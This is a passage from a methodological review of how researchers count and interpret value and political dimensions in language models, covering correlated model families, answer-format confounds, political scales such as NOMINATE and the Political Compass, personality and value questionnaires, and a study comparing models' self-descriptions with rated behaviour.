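where m is the number of models per family and ρ is the correlation between members of a family. Thirty models in five families of six, with a correlation of 0.6, are worth 30/(1 + 5 × 0.6) = 7.5 independent models. With 240 items, chance gives the first component about 6% of the variance if there are 30 independent rows, but about 18% if there are only 7.5. A first component of 15% would pass an ordinary parallel analysis and still be no larger than chance would produce.

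The analyst can correct for this by shuffling whole families instead of single models. Each column then keeps the similarity within families, but a row no longer holds the same family in every column.

Models from different developers are not fully independent either. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini and found that their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, whereas correlations between human forecasters are typically 0.1 to 0.3. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), 15 small models also made correlated errors when estimating quantities, but models from the same family were not distinguishably more alike than others. Both papers measured errors on questions with right answers, which may not predict how similar models' values are, so estimating ρ from the value profiles themselves is safer.

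Leaving out one developer's models at a time shows whether a dimension depends on a single developer. Contreras did this for all 17 developers in the study. Each time, at least 90% of the items stayed on their original factor, and the loadings usually changed little. The exception was a factor for wordiness, whose congruence with the original fell to 0.611 without OpenAI's four models. Such a factor may still describe a real difference, but the difference could be largely between OpenAI's models and everyone else's, in which case the factor would be closer to a cluster than an axis.

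A dimension can pass this test even if it describes only differences between developers. Aldrich, Montgomery and Sparks dealt with the same problem by analysing each party separately. For models, the equivalent is to subtract each family's average from its members' scores, which leaves only the differences within families.

Subtracting each developer's average profile from its models' profiles requires many models per developer. With 25 models from 17 developers, it leaves at most eight dimensions, and a developer with only one model contributes nothing. Six models from each of five developers would suit this test better than one model from each of thirty.

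Linguists have a similar problem, because related languages inherit features from a common ancestor. *Computational Typology* (2025) describes a statistical model that gives each language one component shared with its family and one of its own, then estimates correlations separately at the two levels. A similar model of value profiles could show that warmth and brevity are correlated across developers but not among one developer's models. The number of dimensions could also differ between the two levels.

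It is not always clear which models are related. Kim and colleagues found that a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public link between the two models.

*Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) describes PhyloLM, a method that infers models' ancestry from their outputs. PhyloLM treats each prompt as a gene and the first four characters of the reply as a variant of that gene, then calculates a genetic distance between models. With chatbots, those characters are often a conventional opening, which makes the distances less informative.

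### Simulated tables with a known answer

All these checks can still fail on a table of a particular shape. A researcher can test for this by building artificial tables of that shape with a known number of dimensions, as Aldrich, Montgomery and Sparks did for the Senate.

For a study of 25 models and 240 items, the program gives each artificial model a position on, say, three dimensions and each item a loading on each dimension. To generate an answer, it multiplies the model's positions by the item's loadings, sums the products, and adds as much noise as the repeated questions revealed. The artificial models should also have the same family structure and pattern of missing answers as the real ones. The researcher then runs the complete analysis without the true number of dimensions as an input, and repeats the whole process hundreds of times with one to fifteen dimensions.

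If the analysis returns four dimensions both when there are four and when there are eight, then finding four in the real table shows only that there are at least four. This is likely with so few models, because the analysis can't detect a dimension that accounts for less than about four items' worth of variation.

Simulating tables with no continuous dimensions is also useful. If five model families each have their own value profile, and models within a family differ only by noise, the five family averages can span four dimensions. A method that reports four axes for this table can't distinguish axes from clusters, so the researcher would need to look at the models' positions within each family.

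*A systematic approach to identify and evaluate missing data patterns and mechanisms* (2020) describes a formal version of this approach, the Comparison Data method. The method simulates data with one component, then two, and so on, and stops when adding another no longer brings the simulated data closer to the real data. It takes a lot of computing, and its results generally agree with those of parallel analysis. Simulations designed for one study have the advantage that they can include families and missing answers.

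### Agreement and refusals

A dimension can pass every test described so far and still not be about values, because anything that affects many answers at once will produce a large, stable component that predicts hidden answers well.

Some people tend to agree with survey questions regardless of their content, and chatbots might do the same. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (Braun, 2025) tested five models on questions about legal texts. Each question came in a neutral form with two named options, such as "valid" or "void", and in several yes-or-no forms.

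In English, the models tended to answer "no". Changing the neutral question to a plain yes-or-no question raised the number of answers equivalent to "no" by 31% to 203%, depending on the model. When the question was whether the model disagreed, so that "no" meant agreement, four of the five models still answered "no" more often than their neutral answers implied. Braun found no clear pattern in German or Polish. Models might also behave differently on questions about values.

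Models differ in how strongly they tend to say yes or no regardless of a statement's content, and this habit could look like a value dimension. Researchers can test for it by including opposite statements, such as "Honesty matters more than kindness" and "Kindness matters more than honesty". On a real value dimension, the two should have loadings with opposite signs. If both have the same sign, the dimension probably measures the habit instead. Researchers have to check this before they reverse the scores of negatively worded items, as they usually do.

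Recording a refusal as the midpoint of a scale makes models that often refuse look moderate on sensitive subjects, and differences in refusal rate may then appear as a value dimension. Dropping these models, or the questions they refuse, also distorts the result, because the ones that remain are not a random sample. It is better to record refusals separately and check whether the models' positions on any dimension correlate with their refusal rates.

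Contreras counted typical refusal phrases in models' replies to ordinary requests but did not interpret the count, because human raters tended to judge the models that used more of these phrases as less guarded. No model declined more than 0.1% of the questionnaire items, so refusals of the questionnaire itself were not a concern in that study.

### General capability

Ability is probably the hardest confound to remove, because models differ so much in it. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) reports a factor analysis of 156 models' scores on ten benchmarks covering science, mathematics, programming and other skills. Parallel analysis kept a single factor, which accounted for 75% of the variance, and every benchmark loaded above 0.76 on it. In random data with the same number of models and benchmarks, the first component would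 account for about 16%.

Release dates explain part of this. Newer models tend to be better at everything, so a table that mixes old and new models will have high correlations even between unrelated skills. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between benchmarks and warns that a wide range of release dates raises such correlations.

Krakauer (2026) also argues in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* that models are "not independent draws", and tried analysing each release period separately. On four benchmarks, the first component accounted for 92% of the variance among models released from March 2023 to March 2024, but 64% among those released from September 2024 onwards. These periods contain only eight and four models, respectively. Random data on four models would often give a first component that accounts for about 64% of the variance,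 so the decline is weak evidence that abilities have become more separate.

A model's ability could affect its value profile. A more capable model may identify both sides of a scenario, follow the answer format more closely, or give more consistent answers when the wording changes. Newer models are also trained differently, so their values may have changed along with their abilities. A dimension named "nuance" or "caution" might therefore mostly separate strong models from weak ones.

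To check whether a dimension reflects ability rather than values, the analyst can correlate the models' positions on it with their benchmark scores and release dates. The analyst can also remove the part of each item that these two measures predict and repeat the whole analysis. If the dimension disappears, it may have been measuring ability.

But if a developer made its newer models both more capable and more candid, this correction would also remove a real difference in candour. Comparing models of similar ability released within a few months of each other avoids much of that problem, although it leaves even fewer models to analyse.

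## Do political scales built for people fit language models?

A researcher can place models on a political scale built for people instead of counting dimensions from scratch. Each score then has a familiar meaning, such as "about as liberal as a typical Democrat". But the number of dimensions was derived from data on people or chosen by the scale's designer, and models may differ in ways that people don't.

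*The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) compares models with American legislators, judges and voters. Its 2026 version covers 43 models, though not every model appears in every comparison.

### Legislators, judges and voters

For Congress, the researchers collected 1,221 floor votes on bills from 2007 onwards. They told each model to pretend to be a member of the House and vote yea, nay or abstain. They added the models' answers to the records of 1,327 real members and ran a two-dimensional version of NOMINATE, which places members by how often they vote together. On the first dimension, the parties hardly overlap, and the models span most of the gap between them. GLM 5 Turbo, Qwen 3.5 35B and GPT 5.4 were among the most conservative models, and Llama 3.2 1B, Phi 3.5 MoE and Calme 3.3 3B among the most liberal.

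For the Supreme Court, the models pretended to be a judge in 1,749 cases from 2006 to 2026 and chose one side or neither. Records of the justices' individual votes exist for 1,444 of these cases. The researchers fitted a single dimension to the votes of 16 justices and 40 models, using Antonin Scalia and Ruth Bader Ginsburg to fix which end was conservative. Every model was more liberal than John Roberts and Anthony Kennedy, two moderate conservatives. GLM 5 Turbo was again one of the most conservative models, near the centre of the dimension. A few small models were more liberal than Ketanji Brown Jackson.

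For voters, the researchers used 46 policy questions from the 2022 Cooperative Election Study, a survey of 60,000 Americans, and told the models to answer as a voter. They kept only the first principal component, which explains 32% of the variation and leaves out the other two-thirds. The component is real, since the first component of random answers from that many people would explain only about 2%. The average strong Democrat scored about −3 and the average strong Republican about +4.2. All the models scored on the Democratic side, and GPT-4o and GLM 5 Turbo were considerably more liberal than the average strong Democrat.

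The models had almost no influence on the voter axis, because they supplied only 41 of about 60,000 rows. They supplied 42 of 1,369 rows in the congressional data, so both axes describe how people differ. Models might vary little along these axes and a great deal along another on which people hardly differ. The court axis reflects differences among both people and models, because 40 of its 56 rows are models.

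### The direction of the second congressional axis

Aldahoul and colleagues conclude that models are moderate on partisan issues but liberal on civil rights, which NOMINATE's second dimension is usually taken to measure. However, they describe the direction of this dimension inconsistently. They write that its positive end represents conservative attitudes and contains more Republicans, but also that most models are "well above the Republican distribution" and on the liberal side of the median Democrat. If the positive end is conservative, models above the Republicans should be more conservative than Republicans.

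Flipping an axis doesn't change the fit, so the analyst has to determine which end is liberal by checking members or votes whose position is already known. Until someone does this, the conclusion about civil rights is unreliable. The second dimension also explains very little about how members have voted in recent Congresses, so a model's position on it may depend on a few unusual votes.

### Differences between subjects

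Aldahoul and colleagues also scored each model on each subject in the voter survey, using a scale where 0 is the average strong Democrat and 1 is the average strong Republican.

| Subject | Median voter | GPT-4o | Claude 4.6 Sonnet | Mistral Large | Phi 3.5 MoE | GLM 5 Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health care | 0.39 | −0.21 | −0.21 | −0.21 | −0.21 | −0.90 |
| Guns | 0.33 | −0.02 | 1.05 | 0.06 | 1.13 | 0.50 |
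| Immigration | 0.44 | 0.00 | 0.50 | −0.46 | 0.00 | 1.92 |
| Abortion | 0.26 | −0.34 | 0.70 | −0.34 | 0.65 | 1.26 |
| Climate | 0.14 | −0.26 | 0.37 | −0.26 | −0.65 | −0.41 |
| Police | 0.43 | −0.52 | 0.44 | 0.84 | 1.45 | −0.61 |
| Spending | 0.25 | −0.24 | −0.24 | −0.05 | 0.02 | −1.23 |

A single score describes GPT-4o well because the model is close to strong Democrats, or to their left, on every issue. It describes Phi 3.5 MoE badly because that model is more conservative than the average strong Republican on guns and police, but more liberal than the average strong Democrat on health care and climate.

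The researchers argue that models look moderate overall because their strongly partisan positions on different subjects cancel out. This explanation fits Phi 3.5 MoE better than it fits most models, because the typical model isn't moderate on the voter scale. About half of all the models' positions are more liberal than the average strong Democrat's, but only about 3% are more conservative than the average strong Republican's.

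The subject scores also allow a rough test of whether one dimension is enough to describe the models. GLM 5 Turbo and Qwen 3.5 35B have extreme scores that could distort the result. Across the other 37 models, scores on abortion and immigration correlate at about 0.52. Scores on police correlate at only −0.11 with abortion and −0.05 with immigration, too weakly to distinguish from zero with so few models. Knowing a model's position on abortion therefore helps predict its position on immigration but not on police, which suggests at least two dimensions. The evidence is limited because each score is based on only four to eight questions. A tendency to answer "support" could also raise some scores and lower others, depending on how the questions are worded.

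An overall score can hide similar differences in ordinary conversation. Aldahoul and colleagues took 1,019 political conversations that American users had with older ChatGPT models and put the users' questions to five newer models. Three other models judged whether each answer was conservative, liberal or neutral. Grok 4.1 Fast had the smallest liberal lean of the five, at 7 percentage points, but it gave conservative answers most often and neutral answers less often than three of the other four. It leaned conservative on war and surveillance and liberal on criminal justice. The judges agreed only modestly, so small differences between models mean little.

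### Models that change sides between scales

GLM 5 Turbo is among the most conservative models on the congressional and court scales but among the most liberal on the voter scale. Phi 3.5 MoE is among the most liberal on the congressional scale and among the most conservative on the voter scale.

An extra dimension could cause such reversals. Bills in Congress and survey questions cover different mixtures of subjects, so a model that is liberal on spending but conservative on immigration could be at opposite ends of the two scales. GLM 5 Turbo appears to have this kind of profile, but the profile isn't stable. On the 2024 edition of the survey, it scored 0.08 instead of 1.26 on abortion and 0.80 instead of 1.92 on immigration. On a group of cultural questions it scored 4.41, more than four times as far from the average strong Democrat as the average strong Republican is. A score that extreme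 probably reflects the measurement more than the model's politics.

The models also answered in different roles, as a legislator, a judge and a voter. To test the effect of the voter role, the researchers repeated the survey with the instruction reworded, with no role, and with a request to answer "as an LLM". On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, agreement with the original answers averaged 0.77 for the rewordings, 0.72 without a role and 0.62 for answers as an LLM. The voter role therefore makes only a modest difference to most models, although a model might still answer the survey differently as a legislator.

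Those averages cover only the 33 models that answered at least half of the questions under every instruction, so they leave out GLM 5 Turbo. The researchers could compare its answers with its original ones on 19% of questions when they reworded the role, 4% when it answered as a language model, and none when it had no role. Its reversal is therefore poor evidence for an extra dimension.

Phi 3.5 MoE is a better case because the researchers could compare its answers on 89% of questions when it had no role, and agreement was 0.69. Its votes on bills were less stable, with agreement of 0.66 when the researchers shuffled the order of the options.

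Llama 3.2 1B is an example of how much answering habits can affect a model's political placement. It is one of the most liberal models on NOMINATE's first dimension, but when the researchers shuffled the answer options, its votes on the same bill agreed no more often than chance. When they counted how often models sided with each party on bills from 2023–24, it was one of the two most Republican-leaning models.

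Some habits would make a model look moderate even if it had no moderate opinions. For example, a model that voted yea on everything would side with Democrats on Democratic bills and with Republicans on Republican ones, so NOMINATE would place it between the parties.

*Are LLMs (Really) Ideological?* (Wachter, Radloff and colleagues, 2025) measures refusal and political position on separate scales. The researchers tested Llama 3.2 1B, GPT-3.5, and a liberal and a conservative version of each that they had trained. All six models gave free-form responses to 105 political prompts, and another model sorted each response into one of four levels of agreement or "prefer not to answer". One item response model estimated how readily each language model avoids answering, and a second estimated its left–right position from the answers it did give. The original Llama and GPT-3.5 often avoided the question.

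This approach keeps a model that is reluctant to answer from looking like a centrist. The data are limited, though, because the 630 responses to each prompt came from only six related models.

### Models as consistent as strong partisans

The best evidence for a single scale comes from a measure of consistency. Aldahoul and colleagues coded each conservative answer to the voter survey as +1 and each liberal answer as −1, then calculated the variance of each respondent's answers. If p is the share of conservative answers, this is

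variance = 4p(1 − p)

The variance is 0 for someone who always answers on the same side and 1 for someone who splits evenly. Models averaged 0.60, which corresponds to about 18% of answers on the less common side. Strong partisans were almost the same at 0.61, while the median voter was at 0.79, or about 27%. By this measure, the models' answers are no more mixed than those of strong partisans, the people whom a left–right scale describes best.

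However, the measure depends only on how many conservative answers a respondent gives, not on which questions they answer that way. Two models that each give eight conservative answers have the same variance even if one gives them on police and the other on abortion. The measure would also rate someone in the exact middle of a perfectly one-dimensional scale as maximally inconsistent, because they would give conservative answers to half the questions. The result shows that models' answers are lopsided, but not that one dimension explains the differences between models.

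Models were less consistent on bills and court cases. The researchers coded each choice by whether it matched the Republican or the Democratic majority, and the median variance was 0.66 for bills and 0.99 for cases. A variance of 0.66 corresponds to a split of about 79% to 21%, so only the cases are close to even, although the researchers describe both as roughly even. They suggest that the text of a bill or case rarely makes clear which side is conservative. If so, a model could have consistent opinions and still vote inconsistently.

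### Before and after instruction tuning

A base model has learned only to predict text. Instruction tuning then trains it to follow instructions and give answers that people prefer. Aldahoul and colleagues gave the voter survey to three models before and after instruction tuning. They ran it five times with the options in each order and used each model's most common answer.

| Model | Shift to the left | Variance before | Variance after |
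|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon 3 | 2.9 | 0.97 | 0.67 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 1.0 | 0.77 | 0.57 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 3.4 | 1.00 | 0.63 |

The shifts are in points on the scale where the average strong Democrat is at about −3. All three models ended up near that position and became more consistent. The researchers conclude that tuning largely creates or amplifies the models' partisan lean and also makes their answers more coherent.

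The base models kept most of their answers when the researchers reversed the order of the options, so pure guessing can't explain the increase in consistency. The researchers needed to check this because guesses also produce a variance close to 1. They excluded a fourth base model, Mistral Nemo, which always chose the first option.

The tuned models' scores are closer together than the base models' scores were, although this comparison covers only three models. If tuning pushes most models towards the same point on the left–right scale, the remaining differences between them may lie mostly along other dimensions. The scale could then describe each model's general lean fairly well but be little use for telling models apart.

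### The two fixed axes of the Political Compass

The Political Compass, an online questionnaire from 2001, has two axes fixed in advance. Respondents strongly disagree, disagree, agree or strongly agree with 62 statements. The website then scores them from −10 to 10 on an economic axis (left to right) and a social axis (libertarian to authoritarian).

The website doesn't publish its scoring weights. Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the digital spectrum*, recovered them by submitting 372 random sets of answers and fitting a linear formula to the results from 322 of them. When tested on the other 50, the formula had a typical error of about 0.003 points.

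Each answer adds a fixed amount to one coordinate, except for one statement that counts towards neither. Eighteen statements count towards the economic axis and 43 towards the social axis. Moving from one extreme answer to the other changes the economic coordinate by 1.11 points on average and the social coordinate by 0.47. Random answers therefore vary more on the economic axis, with a standard deviation of 2.0 points, compared with 1.2 on the social axis.

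On average, random answers land at the centre of the map, so a central position may mean that the model's answers don't depend on the statements. Gemma 3 1B, the smallest of eight models in the study, was near the centre, and only half of its answers pointed towards the libertarian left, as expected by chance. Other response patterns can move a model away from the centre. For example, always choosing "strongly disagree" gives an economic score of 0 but a social score of +4.36, which looks clearly authoritarian. Agreement counts as left on half of the economic statements and right on the other half, but the social statements are split unevenly, 31 to 12.

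Debevc and colleagues found that the larger models leaned towards the libertarian left. For each model at each level of numerical precision, they averaged over 300 combinations of language, wording and answer format, including versions with the answer options reversed.

They also told models to adopt various political roles, which shows whether the two axes can move separately. In the authoritarian-left role, 89% of Gemma 3 27B's economic answers leaned left, but only 53% of its social answers leaned authoritarian. For most of the other models the social figure was slightly below half, and the researchers describe the role as failing on that axis. But Gemma's social figure was only about 30% without a role, so the instruction did have an effect. The model became both more left-wing on economics and less libertarian on social questions, which a single axis running from libertarian left to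 authoritarian right couldn't represent.

In *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models*, Bernardelle, Civelli and colleagues (2025) gave seven models 200,000 invented personas. Answers from the largest models covered up to 49% of the map, while answers from models with 7–8 billion parameters covered 14–35%. A single point on the map therefore describes a model in only one role. The researchers acknowledge that the test reduces complex beliefs to a few dimensions.

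### The same questionnaire in other languages

In *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Levy Yeyati, Ciappa and Onofri (2026) gave the official English, Spanish and French versions of the Political Compass to five models, four times each. The table shows the models' average positions in English and French.

| Model | Economic, English | Economic, French | Social, English | Social, French |
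|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | −5.65 | −0.87 | −3.87 | 0.31 |
| GPT-4o | −5.68 | −6.62 | −5.28 | −7.69 |
| GPT-5.2 | −5.71 | −7.43 | −6.09 | −6.92 |
| Qwen-2.5 | −6.28 | −5.96 | −6.03 | −6.65 |
| Mistral Large | −4.87 | −6.18 | −5.35 | −7.39 |

GPT-3.5 moved almost to the centre in French, while most of the others moved further towards the libertarian left. The five models form ten pairs, and four or five of these, depending on the language and axis, were in the opposite order in Spanish or French from English. Some of these reversals mean little because the models were almost tied.

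When Levy Yeyati and colleagues replaced the official versions with machine translations, 12 of the 13 clearest shifts remained, so poor translation isn't the main cause of the shifts. The wording did affect the size of a shift and occasionally its direction.

Debevc and colleagues found smaller effects across 14 languages, often around 0.5 to 0.8 points, and the political roles kept roughly the same arrangement on the map. Shifts of this size hardly matter when comparing a Marxist role with a free-market one, but they can reverse the order of two models whose default positions are half a point apart. Other questionnaires may be less sensitive to language. Levy Yeyati and colleagues cite work by Weeber and colleagues, who gave six models 239 statements from voting-advice websites in five European languages and found very few significant differences.

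Language can also change how many dimensions the map seems to need. Across the five models, the economic and social coordinates correlate at about 0.26 in English and 0.97 in French. The French correlation falls to about 0.05 without GPT-3.5, so it is little evidence that the two axes measure the same thing.

### What an imposed map can reveal

The Political Compass always gives two coordinates, regardless of how many dimensions the models differ along. With enough models, we could tell if two axes were more than necessary, because the coordinates would be strongly correlated in every language and the correlation wouldn't depend on one outlier. But we couldn't tell from the coordinates if two axes were too few. If we treat each of the test's 62 answers as a number, the answers can vary in 62 independent ways. The coordinates are two weighted sums of those numbers, so 60 of the 62 ways leave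 a model's position unchanged.

Two models can therefore share a position on the map and still disagree about a great deal. The social axis combines statements about racial superiority with statements about punishing criminals. If one model is more authoritarian on crime and the other is more authoritarian on race by the same amount, the map may place them at the same point. To find out whether these opinions go together in models, researchers have to analyse the correlations between the 62 answers directly, with enough distinct models to tell a real dimension from chance.

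## How many dimensions appear in models' answers to questions about values?

Studies that analyse the correlations between models' answers report from one dominant dimension to seven factors, and one statistical test suggested nineteen. The studies use different questions. Some compare separate models, while others compare many answers from one model, or the same models under different instructions.

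### Human questionnaires lose their factors

The best-known set of human personality traits is the Big Five: extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness, neuroticism and openness. When people fill in a Big Five questionnaire, their answers to questions about one trait correlate mainly with each other, so the questions form five blocks. If models' answers formed the same blocks, researchers could reuse the human dimensions.

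Sühr, Samadi and colleagues (2023), in *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models*, tested this with a 60-question questionnaire. They had GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 answer as each of 100 personas, such as a vegan who practises yoga and works in marketing, and put each model's answers in a separate table. When they extracted five components from each table, none of the tables showed the five blocks.

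They also tested the five-trait structure directly with the comparative fit index (CFI), where 0 means the structure explains the correlations no better than assuming all the items are unrelated, and 1 is a perfect fit. Researchers usually want at least 0.95. The structure scored between 0.24 and 0.58 for the models, and only 0.71 for people on a similar questionnaire, so the standard is hard to meet. GPT-4's best result was not far below the human one.

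Part of the trouble is that the models often agreed with opposite statements, such as one about being extraverted and one about being introverted. After the researchers reversed the scores for one kind of statement, both kinds should have had the same average. On a five-point scale, the two averages were 0.6 points apart for GPT-4 and about 1.5 points for the other two models. For people, the average gap was close to zero.

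In *Cognitive phantoms in LLMs through the lens of latent variables*, Peereboom, Schwabe and Kleinberg (2024) gave three GPT models a questionnaire on six traits, without using personas. Each model answered it about 400 times, with varying levels of randomness, and the results were compared with those of 365 people. Exploratory factor analysis suggested seven factors for the people, seven for GPT-4 and five for GPT-3.5. The equal number of factors for people and GPT-4 is weak evidence of a similar structure, because the human factors mostly followed the questionnaire's traits, while GPT-4's first factor consisted almost entirely of reverse-scored items, as a habit of agreeing would produce. GPT-4 Turbo answered some questions identically every time, which made factor analysis impossible.

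These results don't show how models differ from one another, because every table came from a single model. Without personas, 400 answers from one model differ mainly by chance, so factors may have little variation to explain. The review *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) describes similar failures for value questionnaires but suggests that the method may be at fault. It cites a study that scored models' free-form text instead of their questionnaire answers and largely recovered the human arrangement of values. The failures may also be less severe in better models. *Personality Traits in Large Language Models* (2023) found stronger signs of structure in larger models and in those trained to follow instructions.

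### Prompts can supply the dimensions

This arrangement of human values comes from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, who placed them around a circle. Neighbouring values, such as independence and novelty-seeking, tend to go together in people, while opposite values, such as independence and conformity, conflict. Two axes summarise the circle: openness to change versus conservation, and self-enhancement versus concern for others.

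Rozen, Bezalel and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLMs have Consistent Values?*, tested whether a single model could reproduce the circle. They gave six models a 57-question survey about 19 values, 300 times with each of five kinds of prompt. With plain instructions, the answers did not resemble those of a human population. When the prompt told the model to answer as a person with a particular value, such as protecting nature from pollution, the correlations between values closely matched the human circle.

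Each of these tables contains answers from only one model, so differences between models can't have produced the circle. It came from the prompts and from what the model had learned about which values people tend to combine. Rozen and colleagues chose to draw the values on a flat map, so its two dimensions don't measure how many dimensions the answers have.

This matters for studies that create extra rows by giving each model several prompts or settings. An early example is *Beyond Human Norms* (Biedma, Yi and colleagues, 2024), which introduced ValueLex, a method for deriving value dimensions from models' own words. The researchers varied settings such as the randomness of the output across more than 30 models and counted each combination of model and settings as a respondent, for a total of 525. When asked to name their values, these respondents produced 43,884 words, which the researchers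 reduced to 197 distinct terms.

The researchers then used factor analysis to group terms that tended to occur together, and they set the number of dimensions by the sizes of the components. They next regrouped the terms by meaning, and GPT-4 named the resulting groups Competence, Character and Integrity. When the researchers used only models without instruction training, they found four dimensions, which resembled the ends of Schwartz's two axes.

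The 525 respondents include the same models at different randomness settings, so far fewer of them are independent. The regrouping step also uses similarities between words rather than differences between models. It may group "accuracy" and "knowledge" because their meanings are similar, even if the models that mention one rarely mention the other.

In *Generative Psycho-Lexical Approach for Constructing Value Systems in Large Language Models*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2025) criticise ValueLex for using an incomplete word list and not testing whether its dimensions were reliable. In their own method, language models extract value-laden statements from a large collection of model outputs, name the values behind them, and remove near-duplicates. An evaluator model then scores each respondent's free-form answers on the remaining values.

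The respondents were 33 models, each under 21 prompts of the kind Rozen and colleagues had used, for a total of 693 rows. PCA produced five factors: Social Responsibility, Risk-taking, Rule-following, Self-competence and Rationality. Ye and colleagues report that this system fits held-out data better than Schwartz's values do and better predicts which of two models is safer.

If the 33 models were identical, however, the 693 rows would contain only 21 different profiles, one for each prompt. These profiles could still differ along as many as 20 dimensions. PCA would find axes, and the axes would also fit held-out rows made with the same prompts, but they would reflect only differences between prompts.

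Real models differ, so the result depends on whether scores vary more across prompts or across models. If a value score has a standard deviation of 2 across prompts and 1 across models, the prompts account for 4/(4 + 1), or 80%, of the variance from these two sources. PCA's first axes capture the largest variation, so they would mostly describe the prompts. Risk-taking and Rule-following do resemble the two ends of Schwartz's first axis, which the prompts were written to cover.

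A researcher could separate the two sources by subtracting each prompt's average across the 33 models before running PCA. Any factors that remained would describe differences between models, including differences in how they respond to the prompts. If a factor disappeared, it would reflect only effects the prompts have on all models alike. Such factors could still help steer a model towards a value, but they would be of little use for describing its default profile.

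### Five factors in 25 models' self-descriptions

Contreras avoided this problem by assigning no personas. The 25 models answered 300 items about themselves, 30 times each. Of these items, 240 were statements to rate from 1 to 5, and the other 60 were scenarios with four possible responses. The factor analysis used only the statements and kept 100 of them, on five factors:

- Responsiveness: adapting to the user and engaging with the request.
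- Deference: staying within the request and withholding judgement.
- Guardedness: being cautious and refusing ambiguous requests.
- Boldness: giving original and opinionated answers.
- Verbosity: adding disclaimers, background and offers of further help.

These are mostly habits of conduct. A model that adds disclaimers might value caution, or it might just have learned to write that way. Some items do set values against each other. A model that would rather refuse a harmless request than risk fulfilling a harmful one puts caution above helpfulness, and one that hides its disagreement with a user puts harmony above candour. But values such as fairness and loyalty barely appear, so the study can't show how many dimensions a broad value profile needs.

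Contreras chose five factors partly by judgement, setting aside the 19 that parallel analysis suggested. A six-factor solution added a factor that only two items clearly supported and that replicated less well.

The five factors explain 31.2% of the variance, barely more than the roughly 30% that five components of random data of this size would explain. The comparison isn't exact, because Contreras analysed repeated answers as separate, down-weighted rows. Random variation between these repeats would lower the share explained by chance, but 31.2% is still weak evidence of real structure.

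The factors replicated very well between the two halves of the answers, and averaging each model's answers before the analysis gave almost the same factors. But both checks used the same 25 models. If each model had a fixed but random opinion on every item, both halves would contain the same random pattern, and the factors computed from it would replicate too.

The content of the factors is better evidence. Six of the 16 Guardedness items come from Contreras's 20 statements about refusals, whereas 16 items drawn at random from the 240 would include only one or two. Half of the ten Boldness items come from the statements about creativity. Random opinions would not group by subject like this, although similar wording might have contributed to the grouping.

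The five-factor model fit poorly in the confirmatory analysis. Its comparative fit index (CFI) was 0.528 when each item could belong to only one factor and 0.646 when items could load on several, both below the threshold of 0.90 set before the study. Contreras points out that the CFI tends to fall when each factor has many items, and a version with only 30 items reached 0.813. The five factors therefore leave many of the correlations between items unexplained, but the CFI doesn't show how many factors would be right.

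A further problem is that the scoring key counts near-opposite statements in the same direction. Disagreeing with any of the 29 Responsiveness items raises a model's score, and these include one statement about following instructions exactly and another about treating instructions as only a starting point. The loadings of these two items imply that models that agree with one tend to agree with the other. Boldness likewise combines stating things plainly with adding reminders that individual situations differ.

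A tendency to agree with statements regardless of their content would produce this pattern. It probably can't explain all five factors, because the strongest correlation between any two of them is 0.38. But Responsiveness, the largest factor, may partly measure how readily a model agrees. Contreras acknowledges that this tendency may make the factors look more consistent than they are.

### Self-descriptions compared with behaviour

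Contreras also tested whether the models behave as they describe themselves. Each of the 25 models responded five times to each of 20 everyday requests, which gave 2,500 responses. A group of 151 people rated 300 of these on the five factors. Three language models rated all of them, except those written by models from their own developers. The table shows how strongly the three measures correlate across the models.

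| Factor | Self-report and people | Self-report and model judges | People and model judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | 0.18 | 0.53 | 0.59 |
| Deference | −0.10 | 0.14 | 0.25 |
| Guardedness | −0.14 | −0.11 | 0.63 |
| Boldness | 0.10 | −0.11 | 0.55 |
| Verbosity | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.53 |
| Average | 0.09 | 0.13 | 0.51 |

The average correlation between self-report and human ratings is 0.09, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.07 to 0.18. Noise in the ratings can't fully explain such a low correlation. Given how consistent the human ratings were, a perfectly accurate self-report would have correlated with them at 0.55 to 0.78, depending on the factor.

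Guardedness is the clearest failure of self-description, because people and model judges largely agreed about which models were guarded. Llama 4 Maverick described itself as slightly less guarded than average, but people rated it almost two standard deviations above average. Verbosity had the highest correlation, at 0.40, but with only 25 models this is not clearly different from zero. Models that described themselves as wordy hardly wrote more words, with a correlation of 0.12.

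The format of the questions matters too. Contreras measured the same tendencies with the 240 statements and the 60 scenarios, and the two formats ranked the models in unrelated orders, with an average correlation of −0.07. The gap between self-report and behaviour may therefore come partly from the difference between filling in a survey and having a conversation. The gap was also measured with only 20 requests, and different ones might have brought out more of the behaviour the items describe.

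On Responsiveness, the models' self-descriptions agreed much better with the model judges (0.53) than with people (0.18). The agreement with the judges remained after adjusting for the length, formatting and enthusiasm of the responses. Training may give language models a shared idea of what a good assistant sounds like, which affects both how they describe themselves and how they rate others. The evidence is tentative because the difference would not be statistically significant after correcting for tests on all five factors.

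If the explanation is right, a researcher who used only model judges to check a self-report dimension could wrongly conclude that it describes behaviour. Using model judges can also change what a dimension measures. Model judges' ratings of verbosity correlated at 0.87 with response length in words, compared with 0.44 for human ratings. Methods that rely on a language model to score values, including Ye and colleagues' method, need the same comparison with human ratings.

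### Moral judgements and differences between developers

Models can also judge other people's conduct instead of describing their own. Kirgis (2025), in *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, had models rate how wrong actions were, from 0 to 4. For example, an employee jokes with competitors about how badly his company did last year. Most of the actions violate one of six "moral foundations" that psychologists have proposed for people: care, fairness, loyalty, authority, sanctity and liberty. A few only break a social convention.

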